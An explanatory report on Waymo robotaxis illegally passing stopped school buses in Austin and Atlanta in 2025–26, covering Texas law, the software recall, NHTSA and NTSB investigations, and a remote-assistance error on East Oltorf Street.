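# Waymo and child safety in 2026: the Santa Monica collision and the Austin school-bus violations

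## Waymo, school-bus law and the federal safety agencies

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Since October 2025, federal investigators have been examining how those taxis behave around children. During the 2025–26 school year, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, and bystanders in Atlanta, Georgia, filmed Waymo cars driving past buses that had stopped for students. Passing a bus in this way is illegal for any driver, and Waymo cars kept doing it after the company changed its software to prevent it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

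*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) lists Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Miami as places where Waymo carried passengers, plus Austin and Atlanta through the ride-hailing firm Uber, with more cities to follow in 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened its school-bus investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That document reports that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. NHTSA had only a single video, from Atlanta, when it opened the case, but it reasoned from the mileage and its talks with Waymo that similar incidents had likely happened before.

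### How the cars drive, and how they ask for help

The cars in both cases ran Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the driving. Waymo classes it as Level 4 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that can drive anywhere) set by the engineering body SAE International. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses the same scale. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the system steers and controls speed while a human watches the road the whole time. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when the system prompts them.

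Level 4 does not require that human, so anyone inside is a passenger. The system does all the driving, but only in set areas or conditions, and if something fails it has to bring the car to a safe stop on its own.

A Level 4 car can request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere. That person does not steer or brake, and the car keeps driving itself. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an early account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes one such request in Austin. A Waymo car had stopped in front of a bus and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past it. An investigator looking into a violation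 like this has to examine the software, the human answer and how the software used that answer.

### What drivers must do at a stopped school bus

On American school buses, flashing yellow lights mean that the bus is about to stop and other drivers should slow down and prepare to stop. Flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, mean that children are getting on or off. According to NHTSA's public guide *School Buses*, all traffic must stop, not only the cars behind the bus, because children often cross the street to reach or leave it.

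Every state bans passing a school bus that is showing its red lights and stop arm. On a two-lane road without a median, Blad reports, traffic in both directions must stop in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. On roads with four lanes or a median, whether oncoming traffic must stop depends on the state, so a company operating in several states needs software that can apply different versions of the rule.

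The Texas version is section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code*. It covers a driver who approaches, from either direction, a bus that has stopped on the road to pick up or drop off a student with its signals on. The driver must stop before reaching the bus. The driver must then stay there until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves the car on, or the signals go off. Any one of these is enough. (NHTSA's advice to the public is stricter: wait until the lights are off, the arm is in and the bus is moving.)

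The duty to stay stopped matters most for Waymo. The company said that because of a software fault, its cars might slow or stop for a bus at first and then keep going, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Under the Texas rule, a car that does this commits the offence even if it stopped first.

Texas drivers don't have to stop for a school bus on a separate roadway, or on a controlled-access highway, such as a freeway, if the bus is in a loading zone and pedestrians may not cross. Roadways count as separate only if they are divided by a space closed to vehicles, a physical barrier, or a section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane alone does not count. East Oltorf Street, where the car sent its query to Michigan, has two through-lanes each way and a left-turn lane in the middle, so a driver in the far eastbound lane must stop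 for a bus on the westbound side even with three lanes between them.

A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. A second within five years carries a fine of $1,000 to $2,000, and the court may suspend the driver's licence for up to six months. A driver who seriously injures someone commits a Class A misdemeanour, the highest class in Texas, and a second such offence is a felony. The legislature wrote these penalties with human drivers in mind. What Texas and its cities can do to a company whose cars have no licensed driver is a separate question of state law.

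### How often people break the rule

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. The usual national figure comes from a yearly survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services (NASDPTS), in which bus drivers count the vehicles that illegally pass them on one day. School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026) reports the latest count, in which 101,334 bus drivers, about 26.2% of the country's total, recorded 56,024 illegal passes. Scaled up to all bus drivers, that is about 213,800 a day, or more than 38.4 million over a 180-day school year. The estimate was 39.3 million the year before and 45.2 million the year before that. Articles from early 2026 often cite 42 million, which is now out of date.

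The scaled-up total assumes that the three-quarters of drivers who did not take part, including all those in 11 states, would have seen passes at the same rate, and that the chosen day was typical. School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, 'Still Too Many'* adds that Florida, California, Georgia and Texas supplied roughly 60% of the reports, and that the survey did not account for route length, traffic, number of stops or type of road. The drivers also count passes while supervising children, with some margin of error. Michael Hout, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, pointed out that the survey does not count the vehicles that stopped legally. This matters for any comparison with Waymo because the survey can give a rate per bus (0.55 passes a day in 2026, the lowest on record) but not the chance that a given driver who meets a stopped bus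 will pass it.

Nearly 64% of the passes in the 2026 count came from the front of the bus, mostly from oncoming traffic. About 3.5% were on the right-hand side, where the door is. That is the highest right-side share since the survey began.

Deaths from illegal passing are rare. NHTSA's *School Bus Safety* reports 63 from 2000 to 2024, about 2.5 a year, and 27 of the dead were pedestrians aged 18 or under. If illegal passing was about as common throughout that period as it is now, there was roughly one death for every 15 million illegal passes. Even a reckless driver would therefore be expected to make a few dozen such passes without injuring anyone, so a record like that is almost no evidence of how dangerous a driver is around buses.

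### NHTSA and the NTSB

Federal law sets safety standards for vehicles and leaves the conduct of drivers to the states, Mark MacCarthy, who studies technology regulation at the Brookings Institution, told Blad. No federal agency licenses drivers. A driverless car fits this division poorly because its driver is part of the vehicle. NHTSA treats an automated driving system (ADS) as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Safety Act, the main federal vehicle-safety statute. If the system drives in a way that poses an unreasonable risk, the agency can pursue that as a defect, much as it would a faulty brake.

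NHTSA has had few other regulatory tools. In July 2026, the federal government was still developing requirements for how driverless cars should behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the engineer Phil Koopman argued for a federal standard with road tests for situations such as stopped school buses and rail crossings. In his view, passing the tests would not prove a car safe, but requiring them would keep plainly incapable vehicles off the road and give NHTSA a clearer basis for ordering recalls.

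The NTSB investigates selected accidents and incidents in depth, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations to specific recipients, such as a manufacturer, a fleet operator or a regulator. It cannot order a recall, fine a company or take a car off the road, and recipients are free to ignore its recommendations. Koopman counts six recommendations on automated vehicles, going back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the response of NHTSA or its parent department unacceptable. Koopman still thinks the investigations are worthwhile, even for incidents that hurt nobody and even if Waymo fixes its own software, because a public report lets other companies learn what would otherwise stay inside Waymo.

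The two agencies also work at different speeds. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about a month after it opens a case and a final report after 12 to 24 months. It opened the Austin case on 23 January 2026 and released its preliminary report on 3 March. The report describes where the vehicles were, what the bus was displaying, and what the car and the remote agent sent each other. The NTSB labels this information as subject to change and is still determining the probable cause, so the report lists the agent's mistaken "No" as one event in the sequence without saying why the car passed the bus.

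### From crash report to recall query

NHTSA gets much of its information about driverless cars through its Standing General Order. The agency first issued the order in 2021; the current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years. Companies named in it must report a crash if the automated driving system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. They have five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle in the crash struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. A company that fails to report risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

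NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies must file these reports before they have verified the details. Companies need not state how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, so the raw counts cannot show which company is safer. A larger limit for the school-bus matter is that the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts with actual or alleged damage, injury or death. An operator therefore does not have to report a car that drives past a school bus's stop arm without hitting anything.

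NHTSA may act on incidents without a crash, but someone has to bring them to its attention, so its two Waymo investigations began differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) gives a crash report as the trigger for the Santa Monica investigation. Waymo told the agency about the collision the day it happened and filed its written report on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened the investigation. Press coverage prompted the school-bus investigation, which NHTSA opened on 17 October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a bus in Atlanta on 22 September.

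NHTSA opened both cases as preliminary evaluations, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. Opening one is not a finding of fault. At this stage the agency describes a suspected problem, estimates how many vehicles share it and gathers evidence on whether it poses an unreasonable risk. It can examine more than whether a car broke a rule. In the school-bus case it asked how the system complies with the law, and in the Santa Monica case it asked whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives a target of eight months for this stage and 18 months for an engineering analysis, the more thorough study that can follow.

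A recall can come at any point, usually without a formal investigation. Manufacturers must legally notify NHTSA of safety defects and provide a free remedy. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 and needed only 88 formal investigations, often because manufacturers chose to act after informal discussions.

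A recall for a software fault is a formal defect report whose remedy is an update. The cars can stay in service, and the update may come before the report. Waymo finished updating its fleet on 17 November 2025, said on 5 December that it would file a recall, and notified NHTSA on 10 December. The next day the agency announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of them already repaired, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported. "Repaired" here means that each car had received the new software, and only later driving could show whether that fixed the fault.

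NHTSA uses a separate procedure, the recall query, to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate. It also has a target of eight months. The agency announced a recall query into the school-bus recall on 9 November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents that prompted it happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix.

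## August to December 2025: school buses passed in Atlanta and Austin, and the first recall

The school year in Austin began on 19 August 2025. A new release of Waymo's driverless software is dated 20 August, but Waymo did not deploy it broadly until mid-September. From the first day of school to 14 November, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The bus drivers had not reported any of them. Travis Pickford, assistant police chief of the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the police found the violations by reviewing the footage. A video from Atlanta had prompted the review.

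### The Atlanta video of 22 September

A passer-by filmed that video on a Monday afternoon, School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta* reported. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm out. The crossing control arm is a bar that swings out from the front of the bus so that children walk far enough ahead for the driver to see them. The Waymo car came from the right-hand side of the bus, where students were getting off.

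According to NHTSA, the car then stopped, turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, and turned left across its front. It turned left again and drove down the road past the whole left side of the bus. It passed the crossing arm, near the students, and then the stop arm on the left side. No safety operator was in the car.

Waymo defended the manoeuvre in a statement to the Austin station KXAN, whose reporting appears in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The company said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. The claim about visibility is plausible for when the car stopped, because the car was on the right of the bus and the stop arm is on the left. It is less convincing for the rest of the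 manoeuvre, when the car crossed in front of the bus and then drove along the side with the stop arm.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six cases of Waymo cars passing Atlanta's stopped school buses since May, the latest on 11 November. The newspaper obtained video of all six. In at least three, the car crossed a double yellow line to get around the bus. In the others, it slowed or stopped briefly before driving on. Atlanta police sent Waymo six notices of violation, which carry a $1,000 fine. The neighbouring DeKalb County school district, part of which lies in Waymo's service area, had no similar reports. Blad reports that the Atlanta total had risen to nine by late January 2026.

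The Atlanta district told its bus drivers to check that driverless cars had stopped completely before opening the bus doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This precaution helps when a car fails to stop, but it does little when a car stops and then drives off while children are crossing, which happens in several of the videos.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, based only on the one Atlanta video. It estimated that 2,000 vehicles used the system it was evaluating. Far more incidents took place in Austin, where the school district was by then finding them on its own recordings.

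### Austin's bus cameras

Austin ISD has cameras on all 519 of its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* dates the current system, from the contractor BusPatrol, to 2024, while KXAN dates the district's first stop-arm cameras to 2016. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said the district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now sees a little over 7,000. He attributed the drop to fewer repeat offenders. The actual drop may be smaller because the lower figure may not cover a full year. The district had already mailed more than 6,700 citations for the new school year when KXAN published the Waymo videos.

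Under a city ordinance, the district's police mail each notice to the vehicle's registered owner, which for every Waymo car is Waymo LLC. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Pickford later argued that because the company paid each ticket on time, it must have known what its cars were doing. Someone at Waymo did handle the notices, but the engineers who could have changed the software may not have seen them.

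By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations. On 29 October the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo, asking it to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines and fix the problem immediately.

KXAN reviewed the footage and found that some cars did not stop for the bus. Others drove past the first of its two stop arms, halted abruptly alongside, and then passed the second. Some stopped for a few seconds and then steered around the bus while the arm was still out. Children were visible in six of the videos. Hafezizadeh said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. Blad notes that human drivers also appear in the footage, in some cases passing the same bus alongside a Waymo car.

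### The software fault

While the district was collecting footage, Waymo's engineers were looking into a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses that had their stop arms out. In October they found a fault, which Waymo described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it used to notify NHTSA of the recall on 10 December.

The fault involved two parts of the software. The older part is a rule that keeps the car from obstructing what Waymo calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The rule is usually sensible, since a car that blocks a bus delays its passengers. The newer part, released on 20 August, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo said the priority-vehicle rule had not caused such behaviour before that release.

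Prediction matters here because whether one vehicle is in another's way depends on where the other is going. A bus that will stay at the kerb for the next minute is not obstructed by a car waiting in front of it. A bus that is about to move off may be. Waymo did not describe the faulty predictions in its filing, but it did give the sequence that followed from them:

1. The car met a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slowed or stopped.
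2. While the car was giving way, the software determined that it might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The software gave clearing the way precedence over staying put.
4. The car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm.

As Waymo describes the sequence, a city bus that the car was supposedly blocking could have set it off, just as the school bus could.

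Waymo's remedy was new software that puts staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on ahead of keeping out of others' way, reversing the earlier order of priority. The company also listed "other enhancements to behavior around school buses" without describing them. It did not say that it had returned to its earlier prediction method.

Changing the software's priorities has an advantage over improving its predictions, because it should keep the car stopped even when a prediction is wrong. But the change can work only if the software has registered that the bus is a school bus and that its signals are on, because otherwise the car has no instruction to stay stopped. The same problem arises if the car asks a person for help and gets a wrong answer, as happened in the January 2026 incident that the NTSB described.

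### The rollout and the incidents during it

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October to release the change as a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. This was the day after the district's first letter and 13 days after NHTSA opened its investigation. The committee also began analysing how much risk the behaviour posed. After testing the hotfix, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

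On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that it had made "certain software updates" to improve how its cars behaved around school buses. The district took this to mean that the updates were in place. But the rollout had begun only that day, so at most some cars had the updates, and Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November. Waymo later told KXAN that it had installed the updates over a period of days.

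Waymo's cars committed five more violations in Austin after the letter, all within nine days, compared with 14 in the 11 weeks before it. These numbers are too small to show that the cars were getting worse, but the district could see no improvement in them either.

On 12 November, a Waymo car in north Austin passed a bus as students were crossing the street. Two days later, on South First Street, another Waymo car stopped while a student walked in front of it, then accelerated before the student had crossed the other lane. The district's lawyers seem to have meant the second case when they described a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road" and then drove through a crosswalk and an intersection where every other vehicle had stopped.

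Waymo said that in the incidents the district had identified, its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle". That could be true even of the South First Street incident, since the student had already left the car's lane. But drivers must stay stopped even when their own lane is clear, and a child who has just crossed one lane may turn back or have a friend following.

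### The district's demand and Waymo's refusal

Austin ISD responded on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to two Waymo lawyers. The district had found three more violations since an exchange of emails two days earlier, bringing the total to 19, or about 1.5 a week. The district's lawyers wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

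The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. The pause was to last until Waymo had made "more in-depth software updates" and could guarantee that its cars would comply with the law. They wanted confirmation by the close of business that day. The two periods total more than eight hours and include both rush hours, so Waymo would have lost much of its business in the city on school days if it had complied.

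Waymo replied the same day and asked to meet the district's leaders in person, but kept its cars on the road. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" and respectfully declined to stop, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Waymo did not publish a risk assessment of its own. When KXAN asked about a pause, the company answered that the updates had meaningfully improved its performance. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that Waymo did not comment on the request when asked.

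The letter also reached NHTSA. On 24 November the head of its defects office wrote to Waymo's director of safety and incident management to ask whether Waymo had stopped operating at the times in question or planned to, whether it had developed or installed an appropriate fix, and whether it would file a recall for that fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

A week later, on 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus while students were getting on. In FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, Sneed said that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. This was Waymo's 20th citation of the school year, and it came two weeks after the company had finished updating its cars. Sneed concluded that the updates had not solved the problem.

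In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman argued that Waymo should have withdrawn its cars long before this. Waymo had included stopped school buses in its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a company intends its automated system to drive, but its cars were handling them wrongly. Koopman thought Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from the domain until it could prove that a fix worked. That would not have required a citywide pause. Waymo could have kept its cars away from known bus stops at their scheduled times, programmed them to treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding, or put safety drivers in the cars that operate near buses.

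Waymo publicly answered such criticism by citing its overall record, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, a pause might have done harm, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Koopman replied that a person who passes a school bus cannot avoid the fine by pointing to an otherwise excellent record. The narrower measures on Koopman's list also weaken the case against acting, since Waymo could have kept most of its cars driving while keeping them out of the one situation they were mishandling.

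### The recall of 3,067 vehicles

On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed what the company knew about the fault, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall the software. This was the day after the incident that led to the 20th citation and eight days after NHTSA asked about a recall. Waymo announced the decision three days later.

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, explained the recall in a statement quoted by Axios, saying that the company was proud of its safety record but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". With the recall, Waymo admitted a problem with its old software, but it said it believed the November updates were enough to make its cars safer and that it would not suspend service around schools.

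Waymo called the recall voluntary, which is accurate in the sense that NHTSA had not ordered it. But a manufacturer that has found a safety defect must report it, so Waymo could only choose whether to classify the behaviour as a defect. It had known about the fault since October and finished installing the hotfix on 17 November without filing a recall. Koopman asked why it had not filed one with this first fix. According to Waymo's chronology, the company started to analyse the risk on 30 October and the Safety Board reached its decision more than a month later. By then the regulator had the district's letter, and another incident had occurred.

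The recall covered all 3,067 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless operation that had run software released on or after 20 August and before 5 November. That was about 50% more vehicles than NHTSA had estimated in October, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers or dealers to notify. The recall did not change how the cars drove, because Waymo had already updated them, but it gave NHTSA a formal statement of the defect and remedy to check later incidents against. NHTSA set out to do this in the recall query that Reuters reported in November 2026.

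In the filing, Waymo accepted that driving past a stopped school bus may carry a higher risk of collision than staying still. It added that the sensors used to detect pedestrians had remained fully functional and that no collision had occurred. Neither school district disputed the last point, and neither had reported an injury, but a few dozen passes are too few to show much about safety.

### How many of the incidents the fault explains

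The five violations that followed Waymo's letter of 5 November are compatible with its account, because some of the cars still had the old software until 17 November and the last of the five happened on 14 November. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November. The South First Street incident also happened on 14 November, so Waymo probably counted it among the 12. If so, either the car had not yet received the update, or it had and the update failed. Determining which would require knowing each car's software version at the time.

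Waymo's explanation covers 12 citations, which leaves many incidents unexplained. Austin alone had recorded 19 by mid-November, and Atlanta six. (KXAN also reported 12 violations by October, but that count covers a different period, starting in August, and is unrelated to Waymo's 12.) An incident becomes a citation only when the police issue a notice, and Waymo attributed at least one uncited event to the fault. In Austin, though, the two counts matched by 1 December, when the district had 20 incidents on record and had issued 20 citations. Even if all of Waymo's 12 citations came from Austin, its explanation doesn't cover seven of the 19 issued there by mid-November.

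Waymo wrote that it was aware of 12 citations "identified as related" to the fault. Some of the other seven may be missing from that count because Waymo had not finished reviewing them by 10 December, or because it did not accept that every cited car had broken the law. The dates suggest that these reasons do not explain all seven. Waymo listed an event on 22 September as the first known result of the fault, but the Austin videos begin on 19 August, the day before the faulty release. Unless Waymo missed earlier cases, the fault did not cause the passes in the first weeks of term. The same applies to any Atlanta incidents that took place in May.

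In Waymo's own chronology, its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with their stop arms out. This wording also suggests that some cars were doing so before the August release, which would then have made an existing problem worse.

The event of 22 September has the same date as the Atlanta video, but Waymo did not say where it happened. Waymo said that the car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded, and that its own monitoring had found the case. NHTSA said that the Atlanta car stopped first, and learned of it from the press, so the two may be separate events. If they are the same event, Waymo changed its explanation between its statement to KXAN and the recall. It told KXAN that the signals on the bus had not been visible, but the recall describes a fault in which a car already giving way to a school bus drives on.

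Koopman's main objection was that the explanation, a fault that made waiting cars set off again, "simply does not match up with the videos". Many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, and at least one stopped only when it was almost past the bus. WSMV described a similar case, in which the car stopped briefly after committing the violation and then drove off. Koopman also doubted the explanation for the cars that did stop, because they generally did not move in a way that would have cleared a path for the bus, and the bus would not leave until its door had closed and its signals were off.

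The second doubt is weaker than the first. Waymo said the software wrongly determined that the car was in the way, and a bus that had no need to move is consistent with that error. The cars that never slowed are harder to reconcile with the recall. Those cases suggest an earlier failure, such as not recognising the bus, misreading its signals or reacting too late.

The incident of 1 December is the clearest case of a problem that the recall did not resolve. The software rollout had ended two weeks earlier, so old software cannot explain the violation. Close timing cannot explain it either, because the bus had not just switched on its red lights. Waymo filed its recall report nine days after the incident and listed no related citation after 14 November. If that omission was a considered judgement, Waymo thought that something other than the recalled fault had caused the violation, and the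 remedy was not designed to prevent it. If the recalled fault did cause it, the remedy had not worked.

On 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for information that would settle most of these questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly than Waymo's recall would a week later. It covered any pass while a stop arm was out, whether or not the car had stopped first, and any pass while a bus was preparing to load or finishing. For each incident over the previous three years, the agency wanted the date, the software version, the causes and whether anyone had issued a citation. It also requested video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, and renderings of the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for others.

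Several of the agency's questions went beyond the fault Waymo had found. The agency asked how the system detects and classifies a stopped school bus, what part remote assistance plays, and what criteria the software or a remote worker uses to decide that a car can pass one. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, nobody outside the company could calculate how often its cars failed or check its claim that the updated software did better than human drivers. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer. An incomplete or late response could bring daily penalties adding up to about $139 million.

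## December 2025 to March 2026: violations after the recall

In early December 2025, around the time Waymo decided on its recall, Austin ISD helped the company study school buses in a parking lot offered by Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport. The district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars. District staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo asked, School Transportation News reported. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said.

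### What a parking lot could teach

Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. School bus lights flash, so they look dark in some camera frames even when they are on, and software has to compare several frames to tell whether they are off. Distance, sunlight and lamp design also affect how the lights look on camera. Recording several makes of bus in a parking lot gives engineers footage for which they know whether the lights were on.

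Better data on bus lights would help the software recognise that a bus has its signals on. Phil Koopman suspected a failure at that step in the videos of cars that never slowed down. The data would not correct the fault behind the recall, which Waymo was about to report to NHTSA. That fault occurred at a later step, when a car that had already slowed or stopped for a bus drove on because its software determined that the car was in the way.

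Waymo did not say that its cars had trouble seeing the lights, and it may have collected the data as a precaution. But The Texas Tribune also said the apparent goal was to recognize school-bus signals better. In mid-January Waymo was still reviewing what it had learned. In March it was testing with the district's buses to understand stop-arm lighting better, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

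A parking lot lacks most of what makes a real stop difficult, such as children crossing and impatient drivers pulling around the bus. Data collected there can help the software recognize a stop arm, but it is little help in predicting what the car will do when the vehicles around it drive past one.

### Six more violations

Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reported that the district had counted 20 violations by 5 December. The table continues from that count. The district or its police gave the totals up to 25, and adding the March incident brings the total to 26.

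| Date | What happened | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 December | A Waymo car passed a bus that had its stop arm out, on the day NHTSA announced the recall | 21 |
| Friday 12 December, or Saturday 13 December | Another car passed a bus with its stop arm out | 22 |
| Friday 19 December | A car drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus | 23 |
| Monday 12 January | A car stopped, requested remote assistance and passed the bus after a wrong answer | 24 |
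| Wednesday 14 January | A violation involving a bus on a special-needs route | 25 |
| Wednesday 25 March | A car passed a bus while students were boarding | 26 |

The second date is uncertain. FOX 7 Austin gives 13 December, but that was a Saturday, when school buses do not normally run. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, an automated news summary, gives 12 December, which is more likely. The summary also describes a December video in which the car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child were crossing. This behaviour fits Waymo's description of the recalled fault, so this may be a case that the new software should have prevented.

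The violation that some accounts date to 19 January probably happened on 19 December. The January date comes from an article in The Verge, which Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* summarised. But 19 January was Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a public holiday. A copy of the article at The Verge Today describes a car in the opposite lane passing a bus as children waited to cross and board, and Blad describes the 19 December incident in nearly the same way. Another incident would also have taken The Verge's total above 24, since the district had already reached that number on 12 January.

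News reports from these months give totals of 22, 23, 24 and 25, and most of the differences come down to what each source was counting and when:

- **22** is the number of incidents that KXAN had found on the district's recordings by mid-January, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying* (2026). Children were visible in seven of them.
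- **24** is the district's own total on 14 January, with the incident of 12 January as the latest.
- **23** appears in Blad's article of 29 January, although the district had already confirmed a higher number. One possible reason is that someone added the four violations between 11 December and 12 January to the widely quoted 19 from November, which would leave out the one on 1 December.
- **25** is the number of tickets that Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, gave The Texas Tribune in early March. It fits the earlier 24 plus the incident of 14 January.

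The tickets were cheap. Particle.news put Waymo's payments at about $7,200 by mid-January, which works out at $300 for each of the 24.

Pickford told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The dates partly support this. Between the end of the software rollout on 17 November and 14 January, the cars committed six known violations in roughly six weeks of school, allowing for the holidays, or about one a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. These are too few violations to show whether there was a modest improvement or none, so Waymo had little public evidence for its mid-January claim of "material improvement in our performance since our software update".

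The evidence became much better over the following weeks. If the 25th ticket was for the incident of 14 January, the district issued no tickets for later violations until at least early March. At a rate of one violation a week, seven weeks without one would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. The police need time to review footage and issue tickets, so the true gap may have been shorter, but something had probably changed. Waymo may have improved the software, changed how it used remote assistance or sent its cars along other routes, but it has not said publicly which. In November 2026 Waymo said it had received no citations since March, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reported.

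The district said in January that violations had continued "even after the November software update and December software recall", and Koopman wrote of two failed fixes. Both accounts count one fix twice, since the recall only formalised the November update. Waymo mentioned only one update in its January statements.

### 12 January on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented incident happened at about 7:55 on a Monday morning, in clear weather on a dry road. The NTSB reconstructed it partly from video. A 2025 Thomas Built school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through lanes.

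1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars, travelling in the same direction as the bus, passed it in the lane alongside.
3. The Waymo car sent its prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus in the right eastbound lane, next to the waiting Waymo.
5. The agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
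6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
7. A car that had been following the Waymo also drove past.

Six vehicles, five of them driven by people, passed the bus without hitting anyone. The Waymo car stopped at first, as the law required, but broke the law when it moved off.

The NTSB gives the order of these events but does not explain why the car requested help. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a version of a Reuters report, the passing cars prompted the request. This is plausible, because driving software generally uses the movements of other vehicles to interpret a scene, and three cars driving past a bus are evidence, though poor evidence, that its signals are off. If so, the human drivers contributed to the error as well as committing the same offence. The Star's report also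 describes the exchange right after mentioning the 14 January incident, so a reader could wrongly think it happened that day. The NTSB says only that the later incident involved a 2023 International bus on a special-needs route.

This failure had a different cause from the recalled fault. The November update gave priority to staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. On East Oltorf Street, the agent answered that this was not a school bus with active signals, so the rule no longer applied. The car would have moved even if the update had worked as Waymo intended.

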